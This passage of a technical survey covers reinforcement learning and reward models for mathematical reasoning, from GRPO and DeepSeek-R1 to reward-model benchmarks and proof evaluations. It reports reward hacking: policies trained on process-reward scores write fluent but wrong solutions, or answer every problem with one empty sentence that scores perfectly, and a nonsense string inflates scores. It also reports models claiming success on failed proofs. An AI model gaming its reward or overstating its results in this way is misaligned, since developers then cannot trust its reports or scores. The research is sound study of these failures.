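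### Reinforcement learning with group-relative advantages

Reinforcement learning samples from the current policy, grades the samples, updates the policy and repeats. The usual algorithm for language models, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network of about the policy's size to predict the reward, and pushes each response up or down according to whether it did better than predicted. *DeepSeekMath* introduces a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of solutions to one problem and uses the group's average reward as the prediction. The advantage of solution i is

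A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight samples are correct, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages total +3.46 for the two right solutions, which training makes more likely, and −3.46 for the six wrong ones, which it makes less likely.

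When only one of eight solutions is right, its advantage rises to +2.65, so rare successes count for more. When all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem. These are also the groups with no correctness preferences. For k right solutions out of n, the positive advantages add up to √(k(n − k)), the square root of the number of preferences in the group, so problems that the policy solves about half the time have the most influence.

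The update increases the probability of solutions with positive advantages and reduces the others, within limits. Let ρ be a solution's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The algorithm maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

minus a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference policy. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, making a right solution up to 20% more probable improves the objective, but going further earns nothing more. This stops a single batch from changing the policy too much.

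### What DeepSeekMath gained from a learned reward

*DeepSeekMath* used a reward model for reinforcement learning, trained on rollout labels in the style of Math-Shepherd, although an answer checker could have supplied the rewards. Training on GSM8K and MATH problems, with 64 samples for each question, raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. Accuracy also rose on two Chinese problem sets, although the training included no problems from them.

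In the smaller model, GRPO with learned rewards beat fine-tuning on fresh solutions that passed the answer checker. The learned reward may not be the reason, because GRPO also makes wrong solutions less likely, while fine-tuning ignores them. Running GRPO with the checker's verdicts as rewards would have separated the effect of the learned reward from the effect of training against wrong solutions.

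Scoring each step worked better than scoring only the finished solution. With step scores, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. For example, if the three steps of solution C, which goes wrong in its last division, have normalised scores of +0.5, +0.4 and −1.9, their advantages are −1.0, −1.5 and −1.9. Training then discourages the faulty division most, whereas a single score for the whole solution would discourage all three steps equally. However, summing the scores can reward the policy for splitting its work into more steps. If every step scores +0.5, the first step's advantage is 1.5 in a three-step solution and 3.0 in a six-step one.

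After training, majority voting was more accurate but coverage was no higher. The policy had become more likely to give right answers it could already find, but it did not solve new problems. For best-of-n, this means that accuracy with a single sample is higher but the upper limit is the same. *DeepSeekMath* suggests that the cause may be ordinary sampling on a familiar set of questions, and proposes tree search as one way to find new solutions.

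### DeepSeek-R1 and the case for answer checking

A year later, DeepSeek stopped using learned rewards for mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which the company made by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without first training it on worked examples. The reward had two parts of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. DeepSeek used rules to check the final answers to mathematics problems and test cases to check programs.

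Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 solutions per question, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions. Single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and voting over 16 solutions reached 86.7%. The solutions also grew much longer as they came to include more checks of earlier work and more alternative approaches.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks. In large-scale training, a policy finds ways to score well without doing the task (reward hacking), and retraining the reward model in response takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. The paper's evidence comes from a different kind of reward model, which judges how helpful a response is. As that reward rose, performance on programming contests fell. The final R1 model still needed such rewards for general conversation, but the team used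 them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer use risked reward hacking.

The team had also tried process rewards and tree search early on, without success. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the team dropped process reward models because intermediate steps in general reasoning are hard to define and to check for correctness, and because a learned process reward would inevitably lead to reward hacking and need retraining. With MCTS, the team faced far more possible continuations than in chess. Limiting the branches at each node left the search stuck on poor solutions, and the value model meant to guide it was hard to train.

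These are a development team's reasons for a decision, and a controlled comparison might have given a different result. DeepSeek's earlier experiments had improved a policy with process rewards, but that policy was much smaller and its solutions were limited to 1,024 tokens. R1-Zero's solutions could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later up to 65,536, and the steps in such long solutions are probably harder for a reward model to judge.

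### Testing process reward models with altered solutions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how well two families of open process reward models withstand this pressure. The Skywork models estimate the probability of success after each step, so a solution's score is its last step's score. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model trained on filtered labels looks for the first wrong step, so a solution's score is its lowest step score.

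They used GPT-4o to alter solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four of the alterations leave the mathematics intact and should not change a good reward model's score. The other four break the connection between problem and solution or add an unfounded assumption, and should lower the score. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the two 7-billion-parameter models.

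| Alteration | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| New numbers in the problem, old solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated problem, old solution | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Problem removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models passed the first half of the test. In the second half, the Qwen model reacted strongly to changed numbers and added assumptions, while the Skywork model reacted much less. The results for unrelated problems are unclear because Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalised the mismatch and Qwen mostly missed it, but the averages slightly suggest the opposite.

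They conclude that such models detect fluent writing and don't verify reasoning. That seems too strong for the Qwen model, which lowered a fluent solution's score by 0.85 because its numbers no longer matched the problem. It is also debatable whether some of the alterations are errors. One adds the unjustified assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, which may not affect the rest of the solution. A model trained to find wrong steps could also reasonably find none in a sound solution shown without its problem.

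In a separate test, they found that an optimised string of meaningless text could greatly raise the smallest model's scores for flawed solutions.

### Training on the score alone

They then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the AIME 2024 problems, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one problem in 30. With the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%.

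The two policies had learned different tricks, and the one trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning. To find out how much of its gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to the AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained policy and 0.472 for the rephrased solutions. Rephrasing thus removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395).

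The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it need not reflect better reasoning, since the policy still solved almost nothing. It could come from any feature of the content that Skywork scores too highly. The 43% lost to rephrasing is surprising given that, in the first test, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02. A reward model can be insensitive to style in ordinary text and still respond to the unusual style that training produces, so a test on fixed solutions gives little assurance about how the reward model will behave during training.

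The policy trained on Qwen's scores stopped solving problems and answered every one with a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is perfect. This is an extreme case of the difference between correctness and value, because the sentence is correct as a first step but brings the policy no closer to an answer. Requiring a final answer would have prevented this particular behavior.

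The choice of policy and problems limits what the experiment can show. The policy rarely solves AIME problems, so there were few correct solutions to reinforce. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight contains no correct solution 92% of the time, and even a perfect answer checker would usually have given it nothing to learn from. Tiwari and colleagues don't report a run with an answer checker for comparison. Their result shows that a policy can reach a very high score without solving the problems, but not that the same reward models would mislead a policy that already solves half of its training problems, as the policy in *DeepSeekMath* did on MATH.

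### Rewarding progress

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewarding a step for how much it improves the chance of success. In the example of adding the numbers from 1 to 100, the three first steps had values of 0.90 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.10 for C. If the policy chooses among them equally often, its chance of success before the first step is their average, 0.46. The progress is then +0.44 for A, −0.08 for B and −0.36 for C. B contains no mistake, but it gets a slightly negative reward because it lowers the policy's chance of success from 0.46 to 0.38.

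Announcing that the solution will proceed step by step doesn't change the chance of success, so the reward for it is about 0. Splitting the work into more steps doesn't increase the total reward, because the changes in value add up to the final value minus the initial value for any number of steps.

Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a second policy, which they call a prover and which must be neither too strong nor too weak. A prover that succeeds from any first step, or from none, cannot distinguish A from C. In their experiments, adding rewards for progress to the outcome reward made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient as using the outcome reward alone. But in practice a learned model has to predict the progress, and a policy could still find steps for which the prediction is too high.

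### Updating the reward model, and mixing rewards

Another approach is to correct the reward model while the policy trains. *DeepSeekMath* did this by periodically training its reward model on solutions from the current policy, mixed with 10% older data. Two rounds improved the results significantly, and most of the gain came in the first.

PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, updates the reward model on every batch. It uses the same kind of ratio as DPO, which lets it do without step labels, but it still needs an answer checker. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so β log (V/G) is a sum with one term for each token. PRIME trains the sum to predict the checker's result and uses each term as the reward for its token. If the policy learns a style that scores well but gives wrong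 answers, the checker marks those solutions wrong and the next update lowers their scores. PRIME at least partly answers the objection in *DeepSeek-R1* about the complexity of retraining, because the policy's own samples supply the data.

A developer can also add the two kinds of reward, as Tiwari and colleagues recommend. Suppose a solution earns 1 for a right answer, plus half its process score. A wrong solution can then earn at most 0.5 and a right one earns at least 1, so a right solution always earns more than a wrong one, whatever their process scores.

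Group-relative advantages weaken this protection on hard problems. Suppose all eight solutions in a group are wrong, two with a process score of 0.3 and six with 0.1. Their rewards are 0.15 and 0.05, but dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if the first two had been correct. In a group with no right answer, the policy trains on the process score alone. If the algorithm subtracts the mean but doesn't divide, the two higher-scoring solutions get only +0.075, compared with +0.75 for a right answer when two of eight are right and the process scores are equal.

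### Tree search inside training

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes MCTS part of reinforcement learning and avoids learned rewards, whereas rStar-Math used MCTS to produce data between rounds of training. The search is meant to find correct solutions to problems that ordinary sampling rarely solves, since a group of sampled solutions provides no correctness signal if none of them is correct.

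One experiment started from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that had already had 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning and was barely improving. The search ran only on problems that the policy solved less than a quarter of the time. It built a tree of steps, and an answer checker scored each finished solution +1 or −1. Each earlier step received a share of that score proportional to its position, so in a ten-step solution the first step got a tenth and the fifth got half. If the search found no correct answer, the policy trained on the wrong solution it was most confident in. The software stored correct solutions the search found for reuse.

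The table compares this with continuing the ordinary training. The score is the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training added to the same policy | GPU hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70 |
| Ordinary, 325 steps | 326 | 61.78 |
| Ordinary, 785 steps | 789 | 62.08 |
| Ordinary, 1,875 steps | 1,883 | 62.02 |
| With tree search, 50 steps | 330 | 62.95 |

Training with tree search scored 1.17 points higher than ordinary training for about the same computation, a small improvement. Wu and colleagues' first plain version lowered the score to 60.27, and the method outperformed ordinary training only after several changes to how the search assigns credit and chooses branches. They report each version on the same six benchmarks as the final result, so the lead may partly reflect choices that happened to suit these problems. Still, this search takes its rewards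 only from the answer checker, unlike the failed attempt with MCTS in *DeepSeek-R1*, which depended on a learned value model. The trained policy uses no search at test time.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

A rise in accuracy is not necessarily evidence that a reward works, because the policy may not have learned anything from it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, either with correct verdicts as the reward or with other signals in their place. Correct rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by about 29 percentage points, and random rewards, which were unrelated to the solution, raised it by about 21. Rewarding wrong answers also produced a large gain.

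The same false rewards often produced little or no improvement in Llama and OLMo models. The Qwen model often worked through problems by writing computer code without running it, and these solutions were correct more often than its others. Training made such solutions more common, whatever the reward. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards largely to clipping, which on average favours what the policy already tends to do.

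A gain on mathematics can therefore come from bringing out an ability the model already had. This fits the unchanged coverage in *DeepSeekMath*. *DeepSeek-R1* likewise attributes much of the potential that training brought out to the base model, and acknowledges that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Rewards can still matter, since correct ones worked best even for Qwen and false ones mostly failed for other models.

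Comparing two rewards on the same policy is more reliable than relying on a single before-and-after figure. For example, tree search beat ordinary training from the same starting point, so the ease of improving a Qwen model can't by itself explain the difference. But when two answer checkers of different quality give similar results, as in the experiments with rule-based and hybrid checkers, the policy may have needed little information from either. A run with random rewards would show how little it needed, and repeating the experiments on a second model family would show whether the finding is specific to the first.

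## Benchmarks of reward models and what their scores predict

The most direct way to judge a reward model is to use it, but that takes a lot of compute. Tracing how its best-of-n choices change as n rises to 1,024 requires more than 500,000 scores on MATH-500 alone, and a training run takes far more compute. A benchmark is a substitute that needs less. It consists of a fixed set of solutions whose correctness the experimenter already knows, and a reward model's score is the share of problems on which it ranks those solutions correctly.

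### One wrong solution, three or nine

In the simplest format, each problem comes with one right and one wrong solution, such as solutions A and C to the problem about Beth's cookies. The reward model passes if it scores the right one higher, so random scores pass half the time. If there are nine wrong solutions and the right one must score highest, random scores pass 10% of the time.

The larger format is harder for good reward models too. Suppose a model ranks a right solution above a wrong one 90% of the time. If the nine comparisons were independent, it would pass 0.9^9, or 39%, of the problems. But all nine involve the same right solution, which will probably outscore every wrong one if its score is high, so the true pass rate is higher. The table assumes that the scores of right and wrong solutions follow normal distributions with the same spread.

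| Pairs ranked correctly | Passes against three | Passes against nine |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 75% | 54% | 33% |
| 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 95% | 88% | 77% |

A score of 33% against nine wrong solutions can therefore describe the same reward model as a score of 75% on pairs.

ProcessBench, discussed earlier under step labels, tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. A ten-step solution therefore has 11 possible answers. The model that passed 95% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4% of the errors gets an F1 score of 7.7, although the plain average of the two figures is 49.5.

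### RewardBench and RewardMATH

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024, and it became the most widely used benchmark of reward models. It covers chat, safety and reasoning. Its mathematics problems come from MATH-500, and each comes with a correct solution written by a person and an incorrect one written by GPT-4. *AceMath* (2024) describes reward models' accuracy on these problems as saturated, at over 95%, and suggests that the difference in style between the human and GPT-4 solutions may be part of the reason.

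People skip steps they can do in their heads. The human solutions average 219 tokens, while step-by-step solutions written by a model average 407. A scorer that gave higher scores to shorter text could do well on such pairs without checking any mathematics.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH, which is meant to remove this cue. GPT-4 rewrites the human solution, and the rewritten version is compared with nine wrong solutions by various models. Most reward models scored about 30% or lower. By the table above, the change of format would lower a score of 95% only to about 77%, so the rest of the drop must come from the solutions themselves.

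The small reward model Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b was among the leaders on RewardBench but scored 7.0% on RewardMATH, which is below chance. Random errors are unlikely to produce a score this low on 500 problems, so the model probably favours some feature that is more common in wrong solutions. The best of the trained reward models, InternLM2-7B, scored 37.3%.

Language models acting as judges mostly scored close to zero because they gave every solution the same mark. The right solution must score higher than all the others, so a tie counts as a failure. These results show that the marks were too coarse to distinguish the right solution, but not that the judges preferred wrong ones.

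The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also cites a finding that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, the source of RewardBench's wrong solutions, are incorrect. If 20% of those solutions were in fact correct, a scorer that responded only to correctness would have to guess on a fifth of the pairs and score about 90%. Accuracy above 95% would then suggest that reward models were using something other than correctness. However, the share of faulty annotations may differ from the share of faulty pairs.

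RewardMATH may also contain a stylistic cue, because GPT-4 rewrote every correct solution, while the incorrect ones come from many models. A reward model that gives higher scores to GPT-4's style would have an advantage.

### Solutions from a single policy

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark mentioned at the start. PPE takes all the solutions to a problem from the same policy, so they don't differ in authorship. It has 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts. The prompts come from five existing test sets, including MATH, and the responses come from four policies.

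They dropped prompts that the policy always or never answered correctly. With a few exceptions, they also dropped prompts with under 10% or over 90% correct answers, partly to exclude lucky guesses. A typical remaining prompt therefore has 4 to 28 correct responses out of 32. This makes comparisons cleaner but leaves out very hard problems, where a reward model has to find one correct solution among many wrong ones.

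A baseline that judges by length alone ranked 50% of the MATH pairs correctly, the same as chance. The best trained reward model managed 79%, and Claude 3.5 as a judge managed 86%. Four reward models that Kim and colleagues also tested ranked between 70% and 73% of the pairs correctly. Under the assumption used in the table above, that corresponds to 26–30% against nine wrong solutions, and on RewardMATH they scored between 20.5% and 37.3%. The results for these models are therefore similar on the two benchmarks, despite the large difference in raw scores.

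With 32 responses per prompt, PPE can also measure how accuracy changes as the reward model chooses among more responses. It records the highest accuracy reached and the accuracy at 32 responses. If the accuracy at 32 is lower than the highest, that is a sign of overoptimisation. A test on pairs could miss this, because a few badly overrated solutions have little effect on average accuracy.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots, to limit overlap with other tests. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one good response and three bad ones. The mathematics part has 183 prompts, ranging from middle-school physics to college calculus. Majority voting gave provisional labels, and the researchers then checked every item by hand. The highest mathematics score it lists is 89.8%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, and the best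 trained reward model scored 77.6%.

One part of the benchmark, called Ties, covers pairs of answers that can't be ranked by correctness. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good. A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the right answers. RewardMATH has only one right solution per problem, so it can't test this.

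### Predicting best-of-n accuracy

A reward model's benchmark score is useful to a developer only if it predicts how well the model will perform in use. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) calls it an open question whether accuracy on fixed preference pairs predicts this.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied which features of a benchmark matter. They tested 14 reward models on 16 designs, all with MATH-500 problems. For each reward model, they also measured how far best-of-n's apparent progress differed from its real progress as n increased:

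γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx

Here x is the square root of the KL divergence, f is the fitted curve for the true reward and g is the curve for the reward model's own score. γ is 0 if the curves coincide, and 0.3 if g is always above f and has 30% more area under it. With accuracy as the true reward, γ was closely related to best-of-64 accuracy on MATH-500 and on problems from the Chinese college entrance exam.

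The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that a straight-line fit to the benchmark score accounts for. Each column is for a different policy.

| Right solution | Wrong solutions | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One by GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4 without preference training | 0.18 | 0.12 |
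| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o solution | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine by randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The first row is RewardBench's design, and its score predicts almost nothing about γ. Rewriting the human solution improves the prediction a little. Most of the improvement comes from taking the wrong solution from a random model instead of always from the same one, and adding eight more wrong solutions contributes less. Three versions of one wrong solution in different styles are a poor substitute for wrong solutions by different models, probably because all three contain much the same mistake.

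These r² values may be higher than a developer would see in practice. The 14 reward models range from nearly useless to good, and differences across a wide range are easier to predict than differences among a few strong candidates. The benchmark designs and γ also use the same 500 problems.

Malik and colleagues tested more reward models on a wider range of tasks. Each of 113 reward models chose among 16 responses from an 8-billion-parameter policy on seven test sets, including GSM8K and MATH. The correlation between the average score on *RewardBench 2* and average best-of-16 performance was 0.87 (r² = 0.76). The benchmark's prompts didn't overlap with the test sets, so a reward model couldn't have raised both scores by memorising the same problems. But many of the 113 were variants the researchers had trained with different settings, so they provide less evidence than 113 unrelated models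 would.

ProcessBench scores have a much weaker link with best-of-n performance. The two reward models described earlier differed by nearly 40 points on ProcessBench but by only 0.4 points in best-of-8. A high ProcessBench score mainly predicts how well a model finds errors.

### Predicting the results of training

Predicting what happens in training is harder, because the policy changes in response to the scores. Kim and colleagues trained two policies with PPO, testing ten reward models on one and nine on the other. Scores from the best benchmark designs had an r² above 0.83 with the trained policies' accuracy. A design whose r² with γ was close to 0.9 reached only 0.74. They connect this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With only nine or ten reward models, a difference between 0.83 and 0.74 could easily be due to chance.

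Malik and colleagues found a weaker relationship in 17 PPO experiments. Reward models with low *RewardBench 2* scores tended to produce poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse policies than these because they came from a different starting model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own starting model instead of using the finished reward model.

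Kim and colleagues also tested reward models from several families, and their benchmark still predicted the results fairly well. This may be because they measured only mathematics, where the weakest reward models were very weak, while Malik and colleagues averaged nine tasks of different kinds.

Frick and colleagues judged the trained policies by how people voted on their answers in an online arena. Among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce policies that did worse in these votes. Malik and colleagues suggest that this may be because some developers had tuned their reward models to the original benchmark. Scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less well for other developers' models than for the ones Malik and colleagues had trained themselves.

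### Solving and judging

A model that can solve a problem should be better at judging other solutions to it. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, compared the MATH accuracy of eight Llama and Qwen models with their scores on RewardMATH and found a correlation of 0.83. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.97.

The models in this experiment scored a solution by the average probability they gave to the tokens of its final answer, given the reasoning before it. Solution C to Beth's problem gets as far as 96 ÷ 16 and then answers 5. A capable model would predict 6 at that point, so C would get a low score. Solution D overlooks that each batch is two dozen, arrives at 48 ÷ 16 and answers 3. That answer follows from the line before it, so D could score well unless the model detects the conflict with the original problem and gives 3 a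 lower probability.

A model's score depends on the method it uses to judge solutions as well as on how well it solves problems. The same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27.1% on RewardMATH by this method, 16.6% when the score was the probability that it would answer "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct, and 13.3% when it had to give the solution a mark. Larger models didn't always score higher, as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 38.5% and the 32-billion-parameter one 40.2%.

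Malik and colleagues saw a similar connection in trained reward models. On the mathematics part of *RewardBench 2*, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and Qwen models are known to be strong at mathematics. A starting model's ability to solve problems thus seems to be a good sign, but it can't replace testing the finished reward model.

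### Missing questions and missing steps

Benchmarks measure how often a reward model is right, but not which parts of the input its scores depend on. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing or changing parts of the input. In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork process reward model scored solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy.

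Removing the question changed the scores and the order of the solutions less than removing half of the steps did. Changing the numbers in the question had a large effect, especially on GSM8K. Tiwari and colleagues found the same contrast in the larger Qwen reward model. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a text is consistent and don't really understand the problem.

The effect on best-of-16 was smaller than this conclusion might suggest. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

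| What the reward model reads | MATH-500 | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution | 83.2 | 95.7 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 64.4 |
| Question and full solution | 85.4 | 96.9 | 45.0 | 38.6 | 66.5 |
| Full solution, no question | 86.0 | 96.1 | 45.3 | 37.1 | 66.1 |
| Question, second half of the steps | 85.4 | 96.0 | 43.1 | 37.5 | 65.5 |

Best-of-16 gains 2.1 points on average when the reward model sees the full input, 1.7 without the question and 1.1 without the first half of the steps. Removing the early steps therefore reduces the gain more than removing the question does, but about half of it remains. On MATH-500, removing the steps does not reduce the gain. The differences are small enough that another set of samples might change the order of the three conditions on some problem sets.

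A reward model can often manage without the question because a good solution repeats most of what the question says. A reader can spot the error in solution C, that 96 ÷ 16 is 5, from the solution alone. Spotting the error in D requires the question, because D's arithmetic is all correct and it only misreads the problem. A reward model that relies on a solution's internal consistency should therefore work well when a policy's main weakness is calculation, and badly when the policy tends to misread problems.

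### Using a trained reward model elsewhere

A reward model for problems that nobody has solved would have to learn from easier problems, because the unsolved ones have no known answers to train on. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* studies this case by training policies and reward models on the three easiest of the five difficulty levels in PRM800K and testing them on harder problems. Its motivating example is the gap between the many problems with known solutions and open ones such as the Millennium Prize Problems.

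RewardMATH provides some indirect evidence because it covers all five levels. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model from the project, apparently the version trained on levels 1 to 3, scored 16.4% in the results that Du and colleagues collected. Math-Shepherd's reward model, which was trained on problems of every level, scored 15.7% with the same rule for combining step scores. Training on easy problems doesn't seem to have put the first model at a disadvantage, but the two reward models were built from different base models and trained on different labels, and neither scored far above the 10% expected by chance.

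Reward models can have more trouble with a new subject than with a new level of mathematics. Zhang and colleagues had five open process reward models choose among eight solutions on six mathematics sets and on MMLU-STEM, which also includes science questions. When the models used the last step's score, their averages across the six mathematics sets ranged from 66.5% to 67.9%, close to the 67.8% of majority voting. On MMLU-STEM, the reward models scored between 66.7% and 76.3%, compared with 84.9% for voting.

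The subject may not be the only cause, because the rule for combining step scores also mattered a lot. One reward model scored 71.7% on MMLU-STEM using only the last step's score and 84.6% using the product of all the step scores. If these models couldn't judge science solutions at all, changing the rule shouldn't have helped so much. Perhaps the final steps of solutions to these questions look different from those in their training data. None of the five models beat majority voting under any rule.

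Lightman and colleagues got better results on 234 exam problems. Their reward model, trained on human step labels for mathematics, also beat voting in chemistry and physics. That model was much larger, and the exam questions also required calculation. Neither result is much evidence about subjects such as history or law, where a single step is harder to check.

### Mathematical text and safety judgments

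Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found a more surprising kind of transfer in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. They trained reward models on 11 million tokens of mathematical web pages, with no correctness labels or human preferences. They split each stretch of text in two and treated the real continuation as the preferred response to the first part, and the continuations of the other texts in the same batch as rejected responses. A batch of 32 gives 32 × 31 = 992 preference pairs, and they trained the reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

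A 3-billion-parameter model's score on *RewardBench 2* rose by up to 16.1 points in mathematics and 5.4 points in safety, which measures how well the model identifies whether a response is right to answer or refuse a request. These gains are the highest reached during training, compared with the same model with an untrained output layer. The trained model's overall score was still only about 36%, and chance is 25% on most parts of the benchmark.

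The safety gain may come from a general skill rather than from anything about safety learned from mathematics. To tell a real continuation from another passage, a reward model has to recognise which text fits what came before, and this helps in judging almost any response. Fan and colleagues compared two collections of mathematical pages, but a comparison with ordinary web pages would show whether the mathematics mattered. The gain was also irregular across batch sizes, at 3.4 points with batches of 8, 8.3 with 16 and 5.4 with 32.

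They also used one of their 7-billion-parameter reward models to train policies by GRPO. It raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy from 26.8% to 42.0% on MATH. The same reward model before its training on web pages raised the policy to 39.9%, so 13.1 of the 15.2 points did not depend on that training. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward model added 0.5 points before its training on web pages and 1.4 points after. As in the experiments with random rewards described earlier, most of the improvement from training is weak evidence of the reward's quality.

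### When a finding carries over

What researchers learn by testing reward models on mathematics could apply to other tasks, even if reward models trained on mathematics are useless for those tasks. Kim and colleagues checked whether their advice on benchmark design held for programming and safety. They built new benchmarks with three good and three bad responses per prompt from various models, then compared nine reward models' scores on these benchmarks with their best-of-16 results on other test sets.

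The new design predicted the programming results better than the existing benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench did. Programming is the easier case because running a program on test cases gives a correctness label, much as an answer checker does. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the mathematics part of *RewardBench 2* predicted best-of-16 results in programming well.

In PPE, taking all responses from the same policy removed length as a cue to correctness in mathematics but evidently not in programming. The baseline that judged by length was right on 50% of the MATH pairs but only 31% of the pairs from the programming test set MBPP-Plus. If this baseline favours longer responses, as its name suggests, a rule that always preferred the shorter program would be right about 69% of the time, and only one of the trained reward models did better. Researchers therefore have to check for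 such cues in every new subject.

The evidence for safety is weaker. The new benchmark's r² was not statistically significant. The rank correlation was above 0.6, but with nine reward models it has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level. Safety also has no answer key, so Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to sort the benchmark's responses into good and bad and to grade the responses that the reward models chose. Some of the agreement between the benchmark and those grades could therefore reflect GPT-4o-mini's preferences.

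## Reports from systems that write proofs

Suppose the task of adding the numbers from 1 to 100 becomes proving that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 for every positive whole number n. One policy's proof pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Another policy checks the formula for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that the pattern continues. Only the first is a proof, but both end with the formula given in the question, so an answer checker that looked at the last line would accept both, and majority voting fails for the same reason.

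The easily obtained correctness label is therefore unavailable, and a person or program has to judge the argument itself. A proof checker can do this exactly if the policy writes in a formal language. For proofs in ordinary prose, a developer needs expert readers or a reward model that imitates them.

### Contest proofs in 2025

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested how well models that were good at finding answers could write proofs. They gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which students qualify through contests that include AIME. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts marked each solution out of seven points, so a perfect score on all six was 42.

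The best model, a May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points, or 30%. Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. The original DeepSeek-R1 got 2.0 points, although the related model R1-Zero had solved 77.9% of the AIME 2024 problems. The gap reflects both the demand for proof and the greater difficulty of USAMO problems.

Some of the errors seem to come from training on final answers. Models often checked a few small cases and then asserted the general rule, which is good enough for finding a number. Many boxed a final answer when the problem didn't ask for one. On one problem, the model QwQ worked out that all even numbers meet the condition and then boxed only the number 2. The models also claimed success in nearly every attempt, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

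Petrov and colleagues then tried three language models as graders, giving each the marking scheme and a correct solution. The table shows the total scores each grader gave four of the tested models.

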